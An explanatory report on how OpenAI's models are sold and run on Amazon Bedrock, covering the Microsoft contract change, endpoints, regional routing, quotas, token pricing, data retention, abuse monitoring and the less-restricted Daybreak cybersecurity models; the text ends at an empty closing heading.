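Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as Microsoft's compensation for ending its exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, but the total is now capped.

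These payments are also "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the October terms, both OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusivity would have ended once the expert panel verified AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. Now a technical breakthrough will neither end the payments nor determine who may sell the models. This is better for customers, because a company signing a three-year contract can plan around a date in 2030 or 2032 but not around a panel's verdict on AGI.

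Finally, Microsoft remains a major shareholder. Thompson considered this the most important point because it helps explain why Microsoft gave up a right it had reportedly been ready to defend in court. Many companies wanted to use AI models through their existing cloud provider. Azure's exclusivity won Microsoft some of those customers, but OpenAI lost sales to the rest, and Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI.

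I find no better explanation in the announcement, which gives only "flexibility" and "certainty" as reasons.

Wes Miller, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, suggested another motive to Foley, saying the change should "help distract regulators" worried about Microsoft locking in its customers.

Before the amendment, AWS customers could not call any of OpenAI's frontier models directly on Bedrock. AWS began offering that the day after the amendment. Foley thought the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's approval to what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both AWS and Google Cloud. That is true of the computing OpenAI rented from them, and arguably of the agent service, but it understates the change for AWS customers.

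### The unpublished contracts

Microsoft and OpenAI have published summaries of their agreements from January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026, but not the contracts. The full texts of their earlier investment and cloud agreements are not public either, nor are the contracts Amazon and OpenAI signed in February 2026. Some of the early terms appear in court exhibits from the Musk lawsuit, mostly in emails and internal memos. The FTC heavily redacted its report.

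Without the contract texts, outsiders cannot check how the companies defined an API product, whether the word "stateless" was in the contract before the dispute, or how long Azure's head start lasts. The April announcement does not mention Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, those rights would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. It is unclear whether the panel still has that role.

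An OpenAI stock market listing could make some of this public, because companies that list in the United States generally have to file their most important contracts, though they may redact parts. OpenAI has started that process, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that its initial filing was confidential.

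## How does a request to an OpenAI model run on Bedrock?

AWS handles a Bedrock request from start to finish. Customers can write requests in OpenAI's format. These go to a separate version of OpenAI's API that AWS operates, according to OpenAI's June 2026 help page *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*. When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 became generally available that month, AWS's version lacked many features of OpenAI's own API and didn't work with some of Bedrock's existing tools. AWS has since closed many of these gaps.

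### From the customer's program to the answer

Suppose an insurer runs its claims software in AWS's Ohio Region and wants GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models that OpenAI released in July, to summarize a ten-page letter.

The software must first authenticate itself. It can sign the request with its AWS credentials, as it would for other AWS services, or attach a Bedrock API key, which works like a password. A key suits programs built for OpenAI's API because OpenAI's software library already uses one. But anyone who steals the key can use it, so AWS recommends long-term keys only for experiments. A program can instead use its AWS credentials to generate a key that expires within 12 hours. *OpenAI GPT-5.5 / GPT-5.4 Are Now GA on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, which also resells Anthropic's products, describes a test of this method the day after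 general availability. A short program using OpenAI's library worked once it had the new address, key and model name.

To run a model, the software needs valid credentials and permission from an administrator. The insurer could let its claims software use Terra but not the more expensive Sol, and block all its other programs from both.

The request then travels to Bedrock, preferably over a private connection through AWS PrivateLink. PrivateLink already worked with Bedrock's older address, and in February AWS extended it to the newer one, where OpenAI's frontier models would first appear (AWS, 2026).

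Mantle, the software behind that address, distributes requests among the machines running the models. It has "isolated queues and durable state", according to AWS (2026), which should keep one customer's burst of traffic from delaying other customers' requests and help long jobs survive a machine failure. Most requests run immediately, but some wait briefly for capacity.

The wait can occasionally be long. Classmethod's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna Are Now Supported* (2026), published the day after those models reached Bedrock, reports that the first call to Terra took almost 80 seconds and the next took about one. Classmethod thought the model probably hadn't been loaded yet. It timed each call only once, so the figures are weak evidence of normal speed.

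After the model writes the summary, AWS returns it and records the call in CloudTrail, its activity log. If the insurer turns on model invocation logging, AWS also saves the letter and the summary in the insurer's storage. This helps an auditor, but it gives the insurer another copy of the customer's letter to protect.

### Three request formats

Developers can write requests to OpenAI's models in three formats.

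Chat Completions is OpenAI's older format, in which the program sends the whole conversation each time. OpenAI's newer Responses API can store earlier exchanges, so the program can send just the next message and a reference to the previous answer. Bedrock has supported the Responses API since December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI* (2025). Even ordinary access to a model can therefore be stateful, which makes the contractual distinction that Microsoft and OpenAI drew in February 2026 look even less clear.

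Converse is AWS's own format, and AWS's *APIs supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommends it for standardizing requests across models. A developer who uses it can switch from Anthropic's Claude to an OpenAI model without rewriting much of the program.

All three formats let a model use tools. To look up a policy number, for example, the insurer's model can return a request for a database search. Normally the insurer's software runs the search and sends back the result. With server-side tools, which work only with the Responses API, Bedrock runs the search itself, so the model can take several steps without returning to the insurer's software. The tool can be one that AWS provides or the customer's own function, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side custom tools using the Responses API* (2026).

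### Two endpoints

Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. The older is `bedrock-runtime` and the newer is `bedrock-mantle`. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* notes that both now run on the Mantle engine, although only one is named after it.

On June 1, 2026, customers could use GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only through the Responses API on `bedrock-mantle`, not through Converse. AWS's sample software for processing documents needed an adapter to use the models, and three of its functions still didn't work with them, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.x Models*. In July, Classmethod got an error when it called GPT-5.6 Sol through Chat Completions.

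In April, Amazon promised to offer the models through "the same Amazon Bedrock APIs and controls customers already use". At general availability, this was only partly true. Customers had AWS permissions, private connections and CloudTrail, but a company that had built its programs on Converse had to change them to use the models. Amazon had also listed guardrails, Bedrock's configurable content filters, among the controls, but they are a feature of `bedrock-runtime`, which didn't yet offer these models.

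AWS largely fixed this on August 17, when it added the three GPT-5.6 models to `bedrock-runtime` with all three formats. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) lists what customers gained for monitoring their use:

- **Logging:** the models work with Bedrock's model invocation logging, which can save requests and answers in the customer's storage.
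- **Metrics:** CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, shows the number of calls and tokens, response times, errors and how often AWS turned requests away for exceeding a limit.
- **Cost reports:** AWS's standard cost tools itemize spending by model.

Previously, `bedrock-mantle` reported token counts to CloudWatch by account, project and model. It had no metric for cached text, so customers had to collect those figures from each response, according to the July guide *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*. Chris Dickens, who works on OpenAI's APIs, wrote the guide with AWS staff.

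For cost tracking, AWS can divide Responses API usage on `bedrock-runtime` only by the identity that made the call. If the insurer runs two products under one identity, it can't use tags to separate their usage. On `bedrock-mantle`, it could separate them by putting each product in its own project.

AWS now recommends `bedrock-runtime` for new applications. The table compares the endpoints for OpenAI's recent frontier models, based mainly on AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* as it stood in late October.

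| | `bedrock-runtime` | `bedrock-mantle` |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Responses, Chat Completions, Converse | Responses, Chat Completions |
| Location | Several Regions, within a geography or worldwide | One Region |
| Server-side tools, including web search | No | Yes |
| Long requests in the background | No | Yes |
| Guardrails | Yes | No |
| Token limits | Input and output combined | Input and output separate |

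The documentation isn't always right about what works. AWS's model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's high-end model from September, lists InvokeModel, another of Bedrock's own formats, as unsupported. But Classmethod's *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports getting an answer that way. Building a product on this would be unwise, since AWS hasn't promised that it will keep working.

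### Where the model runs

Customers can choose which AWS Regions may process a request. With in-Region inference, AWS processes the insurer's letter only in Ohio. With geographic inference, AWS can use any Region in a set, which for a request from Ohio is Ohio, Northern Virginia and Oregon. With global inference, AWS can use any commercial Region that runs the model.

The wider options give customers access to more computing capacity, which helps most when demand suddenly rises. Global inference also costs less per token. But customers give up control over where AWS processes their data, and response times vary with distance.

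A geography can include more than one country. Under the US option for GPT-5.6, a request from AWS's central Canadian Region can run in that Region or in any of three in the United States, according to Dickens in *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*. A Canadian hospital that had to keep records in Canada could not safely use this option.

Customers elsewhere often have less choice. In early November, AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol* model card listed only global inference for callers in Frankfurt, Paris and every other European Region on the card. Australian callers also reach the GPT-5.6 models through global inference, according to HKU SPACE's *Accessing OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock from Australia with global cross-Region inference*, a repost of an AWS article. On August 18, AWS gave customers in India the option of keeping requests to Terra and Luna within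 the country, with processing in Mumbai and Hyderabad (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India*, 2026). That announcement did not include Sol, the strongest of the three models.

In-Region inference, the strictest option, is available for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra only on `bedrock-mantle`, so customers who need it can't use Converse or guardrails there. For Astra, it is available only in Oregon. When Classmethod tried Astra on `bedrock-mantle` in Northern Virginia, it got an error that the model did not exist.

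Global inference can also conflict with a company's security rules. Many companies allow requests only to AWS Regions they have approved, and such a rule rejects global requests because their Region is listed as "unspecified". Dickens recommends an exception for these model requests alone, since adding "unspecified" to the approved Regions would loosen the rule for every AWS service.

Logs and metrics stay in the Region where the request began. CloudTrail records which Region processed the request, but customers can see this only afterward. OpenAI tells customers whose workloads have location requirements to check the possible destinations in advance and not to rely on the Region in the endpoint's address.

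### Quotas

AWS limits how many tokens an account can process per minute. On `bedrock-runtime`, one quota covers a model's input and output together, and each output token counts ten times as much as an input token. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* states this rule for all three GPT-5.6 models, and the model card for AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* applies it to that model too. The calculation is:

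Quota used = new input tokens + input tokens written to the cache + 10 × output tokens

The cache holds text that Bedrock has already processed, such as a long set of instructions that a program sends with every request. Text that Bedrock reads from the cache does not count toward the quota.

In Dickens' example, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens uses 12,000 tokens of quota, but the customer pays for only 3,000.

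The rule allows much more reading than writing. With a quota of one million tokens per minute, the insurer could summarize 66 documents a minute if each had 10,000 input tokens and a 500-token summary. If it instead wrote 10,000-token reports from 500-token notes, it could finish only nine a minute, although each job would involve the same total number of tokens.

AWS applies the same factor of ten to several recent Claude models, and a factor of 15 to Claude version 4.8, so the rule does not put OpenAI at a particular disadvantage. The rule probably exists because a model can process much of its input at once but has to produce its output one token at a time, which keeps the machines busy for longer.

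A program can also hit the quota by setting the maximum answer length too high. When a request arrives, Bedrock reserves enough quota for the input plus the longest answer the program allows. If the request in Dickens' example allowed an answer of 32,000 tokens, Bedrock would initially reserve 34,000 tokens and later adjust this to the 12,000 actually used. A program that sends many such requests at once may have some rejected even though its answers are short.

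The factor of ten does not apply on `bedrock-mantle`, which has separate quotas for input and output and no limit on the number of requests. But according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, if an account reaches its output quota partway through an answer, the model stops writing. The customer then receives the incomplete answer with a note that it was cut off, so a program should check for that note before using the text.

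### What is different from calling OpenAI directly

The main early difference was the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. In July, OpenAI listed 1.05 million tokens for GPT-5.6, but Bedrock allowed only 272,000, roughly 200,000 English words. That is plenty for an insurance claim but could be too little for a large program's source code. AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol* still listed 272,000 in early August, while Dickens gave one million on August 20. By November, the model card listed the full 1.05 million.

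Bedrock still offers fewer service tiers for OpenAI's models than for models in general. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are available only in the Standard tier, in which customers pay by the token. They can't pay extra for faster responses, accept slower ones for a discount or reserve capacity for a fixed term. Classmethod found the same restriction for GPT-5.6 in July.

Bedrock has caught up on many other features. In June, OpenAI warned that streaming, image input, prompt caching, web search and computer use might be missing or limited. Streaming sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and Classmethod had it working with all three GPT-5.6 models by mid-July. By November 29, OpenAI listed all five features as available, though web search was available only on `bedrock-mantle`. For computer use, the model chooses what to click or type, and the customer's software performs those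 actions.

OpenAI's November list still shows several features that its own API has and Bedrock lacks:

- hosted file search, which finds relevant passages in a customer's documents
- the shell tool, which lets a model run commands
- image generation as a tool
- connections to remote MCP servers, which give models access to outside tools and data through a common standard
- Pro mode
- WebSocket connections, and the ability to redirect a model while it is still working
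- a beta feature for running multiple agents

The insurer doesn't need any of the missing features to summarize letters. A company building an agent might need several, and would then have to write replacements, use another AWS service or call OpenAI directly. Changing just the address in an existing program works only if the program doesn't depend on a missing feature.

New models also reach Bedrock slightly after OpenAI releases them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and it probably reached Bedrock on July 13, the date given by both AWS's model card and Classmethod. Amazon's log gives July 9 for Bedrock, but the model card is more likely to be right because it records each model's launch individually. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and it reached Bedrock on September 8. Both delays are much shorter than the one for GPT-5.5, which took more than five weeks to become generally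 available on Bedrock.

The short delays also limit how much Microsoft could have gained from its contractual head start. Azure had these models at most four or five days before AWS, unless it got them before OpenAI's own customers did.

### The chips

AWS's model cards and OpenAI's guide do not name the chips that run these models. Amazon says its security prevents operators from accessing data "at the chip", but does not specify which chip.

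Ordinary requests probably run on a mix of Trainium chips and graphics processors similar to the one Matt Garman described in April for Bedrock Managed Agents. His description is still the best evidence, because that service runs its inference on Bedrock. The split could differ by model or Region, and customers can't choose which chips their requests use.

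## What do customers pay?

Customers pay for OpenAI's models on Bedrock by the token. If AWS may process a request in any Region, it charges the same standard price as OpenAI. AWS charges 10 percent more to keep the request within one Region or geography, and OpenAI also adds 10 percent for regional processing. Their discounts differ more. OpenAI charges less for work that can wait, while Bedrock can be much cheaper for a company that has already committed to spending the money with AWS.

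### How AWS counts tokens

Classmethod asked GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock to explain the service's features, using 16 input tokens and 1,010 output tokens. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the exchange cost about five cents, nearly all of it for output. Customers are also charged for the model's reasoning, the working it produces before its answer, which they may never see. In this case, reasoning accounted for 145 of the output tokens.

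AWS charges four different rates. These are the prices per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra with global routing and prompts of normal length:

- Fresh input costs $10. Bedrock processes this text from scratch.
- Cache writes cost $12.50. Bedrock processes the text and keeps the result for 30 minutes.
- Cache reads, which reuse that result, cost $1.
- Output costs $50.

Customers pay the cache-write price instead of the fresh-input price, so storing text adds 25 percent to the cost of sending it. The savings exceed that extra charge the first time a program reuses the text. Sending the same 100,000-token manual twice costs $2.00 without the cache and $1.35 with it.

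Caching is on by default for the GPT-5.6 models. It works when prompts begin with at least 1,024 identical tokens, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing explicit prompt caching for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, another repost of an AWS article. A program that puts the current time at the top of every prompt therefore loses the discount, even if the rest of the prompt never changes. Developers can also mark the reusable part themselves, which usually lets Bedrock reuse more of the prompt.

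### Does Bedrock match OpenAI's prices?

AWS wrote in June, "Pricing matches OpenAI first-party rates" (*GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available*, 2026). The table compares the latest listed prices to check this claim. Each cell gives the price per million uncached input tokens, then per million output tokens, for prompts of up to 272,000 tokens.

| Model | Bedrock, global | Bedrock, one Region or geography | OpenAI, standard |
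|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $8.80 / $44 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $11 / $55 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional) | $4 / $20 | $4.40 / $22 | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $2.20 / $13.20 | $2 / $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.22 / $1.32 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra come from its *Flagship models* list as of late November. Its Bedrock prices come from a price tracker, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), as of the day after OpenAI released the model. AWS's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives Luna's prices on Bedrock. The middle column is based on the assumption that Sol and Terra carry the same 10 percent premium as the other three models.

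Sol's promotional price may have expired. OpenAI listed November 30 as the end date, so unless the companies extended the promotion again, Sol is back to $5 for input and $30 for output.

AWS's statement is therefore accurate for global routing. AWS has also matched OpenAI's price changes. On July 30, it cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and Terra by 20 percent, the same day OpenAI did, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). It also cut the price of Sol on the same day as OpenAI, August 21 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). Classmethod compared the prices after the August cut and also found that they matched (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol on Amazon Bedrock Has Had Its Price Reduced*).

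For very long prompts to GPT-6 Astra, AWS charges $22 for input and $82.50 for output within a Region, 10 percent more than the $20 and $75 it charges with global routing. OpenAI also adds 10 percent when customers have it process data in a particular region, for any model released on or after March 5, 2026. ModelIndex.ai shows the same gap on Microsoft's Azure. A bank that has to keep its data in one place would therefore pay about the same from any of the three sellers.

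Bedrock customers who need web search or long background requests must use GPT-6 Astra in a single Region, so some pay the premium even though they don't care about location. Customers who buy directly from OpenAI can use web search at the standard rate, plus a fee for each search.

Bedrock also lacks some of OpenAI's discounts. OpenAI charges half price for GPT-6 Astra in Batch, where a customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. AWS's price table for the model has no batch rate. An insurer sorting a million old claims with no urgent deadline could pay OpenAI's batch rates of $5 for input and $25 for output, instead of $10 and $50 on Bedrock. For GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, OpenAI also takes 30 percent off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40 percent off those that can wait up to eight.

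Token prices are also a poor guide to what a finished task costs, because models need different numbers of tokens. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). OpenAI had lowered its prices by only 20 percent, and by 60 percent for cached input. Even if the whole bill had been for cached input, the lower prices alone would have left 40 percent of the old cost, so the newer model must also have used fewer tokens.

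### What a coding session costs

Suppose a developer has Codex fix a bug using GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. The session uses 2 million cache-read tokens, 200,000 fresh input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. The cache-read count is so high because a coding agent resends the instructions, files and earlier steps with every request.

The price depends partly on how long each prompt is. Once a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of input and caching and raises the price of output by 50%. The higher prices apply to the full request, not just the tokens over the limit. AWS raises its long-context prices by the same proportions. With global routing, an uncached prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises that to $5.44. The rule also covers GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra launch* (2026).

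The limit applies to each prompt, not to the session's total. The 2.2 million input tokens in this example could not fit into one request anyway, since the model can work with only 1.05 million at once. If the session began with an empty cache, all its new text, including the output, comes to 250,000 tokens. No prompt would then pass 272,000, so the lower prices apply throughout:

| | Tokens | Global | In-Region |
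|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 2,000,000 | $2.00 | $2.20 |
| Fresh input | 200,000 | $2.00 | $2.20 |
| Output | 50,000 | $2.50 | $2.75 |
| Total | 2,250,000 | $6.50 | $7.15 |

A real bill would probably be slightly higher, because Bedrock must write text to the cache before Codex can read it from there. If Bedrock writes all 200,000 new input tokens to the cache, the totals rise to $7.00 and $7.70. The same session would cost $24.50 with global routing and no cache.

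If every prompt were over the limit, the session in the table would cost $11.75 with global routing and about $12.93 in one Region. Customers can therefore save money by starting a new session, or having the agent summarize its earlier work, before the context gets that long, and this affects the cost much more than their choice of Region.

Breaks can also cost money. If a developer returns from a two-hour meeting to a session with 200,000 tokens of context and the cache has expired, writing the context to the cache again costs $2.50, while reading it from the cache would have cost 20 cents. OpenAI sells a 12-hour cache for GPT-6 Astra at $25 per million tokens written, but AWS lists only the 30-minute cache.

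At the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices, the same session would cost $4.80 including cache writes, 31 percent less than the $7.00 for GPT-6 Astra. Most coding sessions reread a lot of text, so they benefit particularly from the lower price of cached input.

### Why an AWS commitment matters at equal prices

A company might have promised to spend $10 million on AWS this year but expect to need only $9 million of computing and storage. It might also want to use $1 million worth of OpenAI's models.

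If a company is $1 million short of a $10 million AWS commitment and buys $1 million of model usage directly from OpenAI, it pays $11 million in total, because a customer generally owes AWS any shortfall. If it uses the models through Bedrock instead, that spending counts toward the commitment and the total is $10 million, although the price per token is the same. Even if it needed in-Region processing and paid 10 percent more for the models, the total would be only $10.1 million.

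The benefit depends on the gap. If the company were already going to spend $10.5 million on other AWS services, it would pay $11.5 million in total however it bought the models. Buying through Bedrock might still help the company negotiate its next commitment, since a customer that expects to spend more can usually ask for a better discount.

Amazon (2026) also promotes Bedrock as a way to avoid a separate purchase process. A careful company will still want its lawyers to read GPT-6 Astra's own license terms, which AWS links to on the model's page.

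AWS says that use of these models counts toward a customer's spending commitment, but it does not say that the customer's commitment discount applies to them. A company that gets 10 percent off its AWS computing might pay full price for GPT-6 Astra and still have every dollar count toward its $10 million commitment.

I suspect general AWS discounts don't apply to GPT-6 Astra, because it has a product number in AWS Marketplace and those discounts often exclude Marketplace purchases. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private contracts. For everyone else, list price is the safer budget assumption until AWS confirms a discount in writing. OpenAI announced credits for eligible AWS customers on December 1, but these don't lower the price per token.

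### Paying for Codex by token or by subscription

A company that uses Codex through Bedrock pays AWS for the tokens Codex uses. At $7 a session, a developer who runs three sessions on each of 20 working days costs $420 a month, and a colleague who runs two sessions in the month costs $14. Paying by token suits a company whose developers use Codex very unevenly, but it makes the monthly bill harder to predict, because one agent left running over a weekend could cost more than a team's normal work.

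With a subscription such as ChatGPT Enterprise, a company instead pays for its staff to use a package that includes Codex. The subscription is separate from Bedrock usage even when bought through AWS Marketplace, though both can count toward an AWS commitment.

A subscription doesn't always mean a fixed bill, either. OpenAI also has token rates for Codex and ChatGPT Work activity, and it warns that extras such as web search, fast mode and regional processing may add charges. However, developers who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT do not pay extra for long context, which matters for large coding projects. On Bedrock, the input price doubles once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens.

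## Who can see customers' data, and who guards against misuse?

AWS promises that OpenAI does not see customers' prompts to its models on Bedrock or the models' responses. AWS therefore looks for abuse itself, mostly with automated checks, and keeps suspicious traffic for up to 30 days. OpenAI's cybersecurity models refuse fewer risky requests than its ordinary models do, so OpenAI has to approve customers before AWS gives them access to those models.

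### What the companies promise about data

In July, Amazon promised that AWS would process requests to the GPT-5.6 models within a Region, on hardware that AWS's own operators could not access. In September, it told customers that their use of GPT-6 Astra would not train models and that they did not have to share data with OpenAI.

AWS explains most clearly how it keeps customers' data from OpenAI. It runs each AI company's models in a dedicated AWS account that the company cannot enter, and requests stay on AWS's network, according to its page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The page covers Bedrock in general, but applied to OpenAI, it means that a letter the insurer sends to GPT-5.6 Terra for a summary never reaches OpenAI's machines.

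This also makes the promise about training easier to believe, since OpenAI cannot train on text it never receives. AWS handles the text, and customers can't observe everything it does with that text, so they have to trust its promise not to train on it either. Customers can check the promise about location a little better because CloudTrail, AWS's own logging service, records the Region that processed each request.

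Customers have to take the promise about hardware largely on trust. *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, says the promise applies "during inference" but doesn't explain how the chips block access.

Amazon wrote in August that OpenAI's cybersecurity models were designed so that "no one can access customer prompts or outputs", but AWS stores some of that text after the model has answered. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that the company's rule against operator access has exceptions for detecting abuse.

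Customers have some control over storage. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting called "none", under which AWS writes no requests or answers to durable storage. With this setting, Bedrock rejects requests to any model that requires retention. It should therefore block the insurer's requests to OpenAI's frontier models until AWS approves the insurer's account for zero retention.

Under the "default" setting, each model's own policy applies. The Responses API also saves conversations unless the developer turns that off, and even then AWS may keep a copy, which the customer can't retrieve, for safety checks. The settings apply to one Region at a time, so if the insurer picks "none" in Ohio and later sends requests to Oregon, it has to pick "none" again there. AWS stores retained text in the Region where the model ran, so with global routing a flagged letter from Ohio could be stored in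 another country for a month.

### Who looks for abuse on Bedrock?

AWS does most of the work of guarding against misuse. A program called a classifier sorts traffic into categories and flags requests that may break the rules. For all of OpenAI's models except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps flagged requests and answers for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on them. AWS added the 30-day limit to its Service Terms on June 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's first frontier models were just entering full service on Bedrock then.

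AWS requires human review for only three models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With any model, however, if AWS suspects that an image shows child sexual abuse, it may block the request, have staff look at the image and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority.

If AWS suspects another violation, it may email the customer to ask what the customer is doing. AWS can suspend access if the customer broke the rules or doesn't reply. A company could lose access to the models by missing that email if its AWS account still lists the address of someone who has left.

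AWS says it does not share the retained text with OpenAI. It doesn't say whether it tells OpenAI which customers have misused a model. If AWS doesn't tell OpenAI, a customer that AWS suspends could open an account with OpenAI, which would have no reason to be suspicious.

Customers have to follow both AWS's and OpenAI's rules, and AWS enforces them on Bedrock. AWS may check for violations of its own acceptable use policy and Service Terms, or of the model developer's policy. The insurer is also responsible for what its users type, even if a claims agent uses its chatbot to write phishing emails.

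OpenAI's main protection against misuse on Bedrock is training its models to refuse certain requests. This training still applies when AWS runs the model, even if OpenAI knows little about the customer. AWS notes that refusal behavior differs between models and even between versions of the same model.

OpenAI probably also helps decide which customers can have zero data retention. Customers request it from their AWS account team, and AWS evaluates each account and model "in coordination with the model provider".

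### The cybersecurity models

A request to reproduce a software flaw looks the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or from someone planning to rob the bank, so general-purpose models often refuse both. Many defenders had run into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved defenders access to its models with looser restrictions. On August 10, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for security work. Days earlier, it had delayed the release of Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argued for giving trusted defenders such models before attackers could use offensive AI at scale.

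Daybreak came to Bedrock on August 11, with two levels of access:

- **Daybreak Blue** offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. AWS recommends it as the starting point for most security teams.
- **Daybreak Red** offers GPT-5.6 Cyber for more advanced work, including reproducing attacks and testing whether a flaw is really exploitable.

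Even Blue removes more restrictions than AWS's wording suggests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes Blue as Sol without the cyber restrictions that OpenAI normally places around the model. Sol can still refuse some requests because of its training.

A company first enrolls with OpenAI, directly or with help from its AWS account team. Once OpenAI approves it, the company asks AWS to turn on access. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) gives the enrollment requirement but not the criteria for approval. AWS's listing for GPT-5.6 Cyber allows the company to use the model only on systems it owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

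Approved customers could initially use the model in only one Region. AWS's launch post lists that Region as Northern Virginia, but its technical page for the model, *Daybreak Red*, lists Ohio. The model costs $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens, about two and a half times the regular price of GPT-5.6 Sol within one Region.

AWS argues that stronger identity checks, monitoring and access controls make up for fewer refusals. The monitoring seems weaker than the identity checks, because AWS describes the same automated checks and 30-day storage of flagged traffic that apply to OpenAI's ordinary models, and Daybreak customers can also request zero retention. The companies therefore depend heavily on approving the right people.

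Approval also has limits, because OpenAI and AWS approve a company rather than each request it later makes. Someone who steals an approved company's credentials could use the model too. In its sample code for GPT-5.6 Cyber, AWS tells customers to create a long-term API key, a type it otherwise recommends only for experiments. Approved security firms can also build the models into products and services for their own clients, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI may know little about those clients, even if it knows the firms well.

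### GovCloud and the December expansion

AWS GovCloud is a separate group of Regions for US government agencies and companies with strict data rules. When GPT-5.4 arrived there in June, AWS promised that data would stay inside GovCloud. *OpenAI bringt Cyber-KI Daybreak Red in die AWS GovCloud* (Schock, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Cyber in the US-East GovCloud Region for approved agencies on November 4.

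Three weeks later, AWS added access through `bedrock-runtime`, with an option to route requests across its US government Regions. Agencies still need approval from OpenAI and then access from AWS, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026).

On December 1, the companies brought newer models to Bedrock. Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized version of GPT-6 Astra, and Blue customers got GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on a security test called ExploitGym, up from 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to oaoage's *GPT-6 Cyber・Sol・Luna が Amazon Bedrock に* (2026). This large improvement, in under four months, makes mistakenly approving a customer more harmful.

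GPT-6.2 Cyber is due soon. *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Sam Altman wants such models to be released on Bedrock the same day OpenAI releases them. At the same event, Matt Garman said that attackers now need about two minutes to exploit a newly discovered flaw, down from months. He was promoting a security product, but if he is even roughly right, defenders can't wait long for a new model.

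JPMorgan Chase is using the cybersecurity models on Bedrock to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI is also connecting Daybreak to AWS Continuum, a service that looks for flaws in code, so that security teams can decide what to fix first and test fixes before releasing them.

To attract more defenders, OpenAI is funding up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services industries. Each eligible customer can get $50,000, so the full sum would cover 500 customers. The credits expire on March 31, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026).

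At GPT-5.6 Cyber's list price, a security review that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $220 without caching. A water company could run about 227 of these reviews on its credits, if the credits cover that model. That would make a decent trial, but the company would still need people to fix the problems the model finds.

### Does keeping data from OpenAI weaken oversight?

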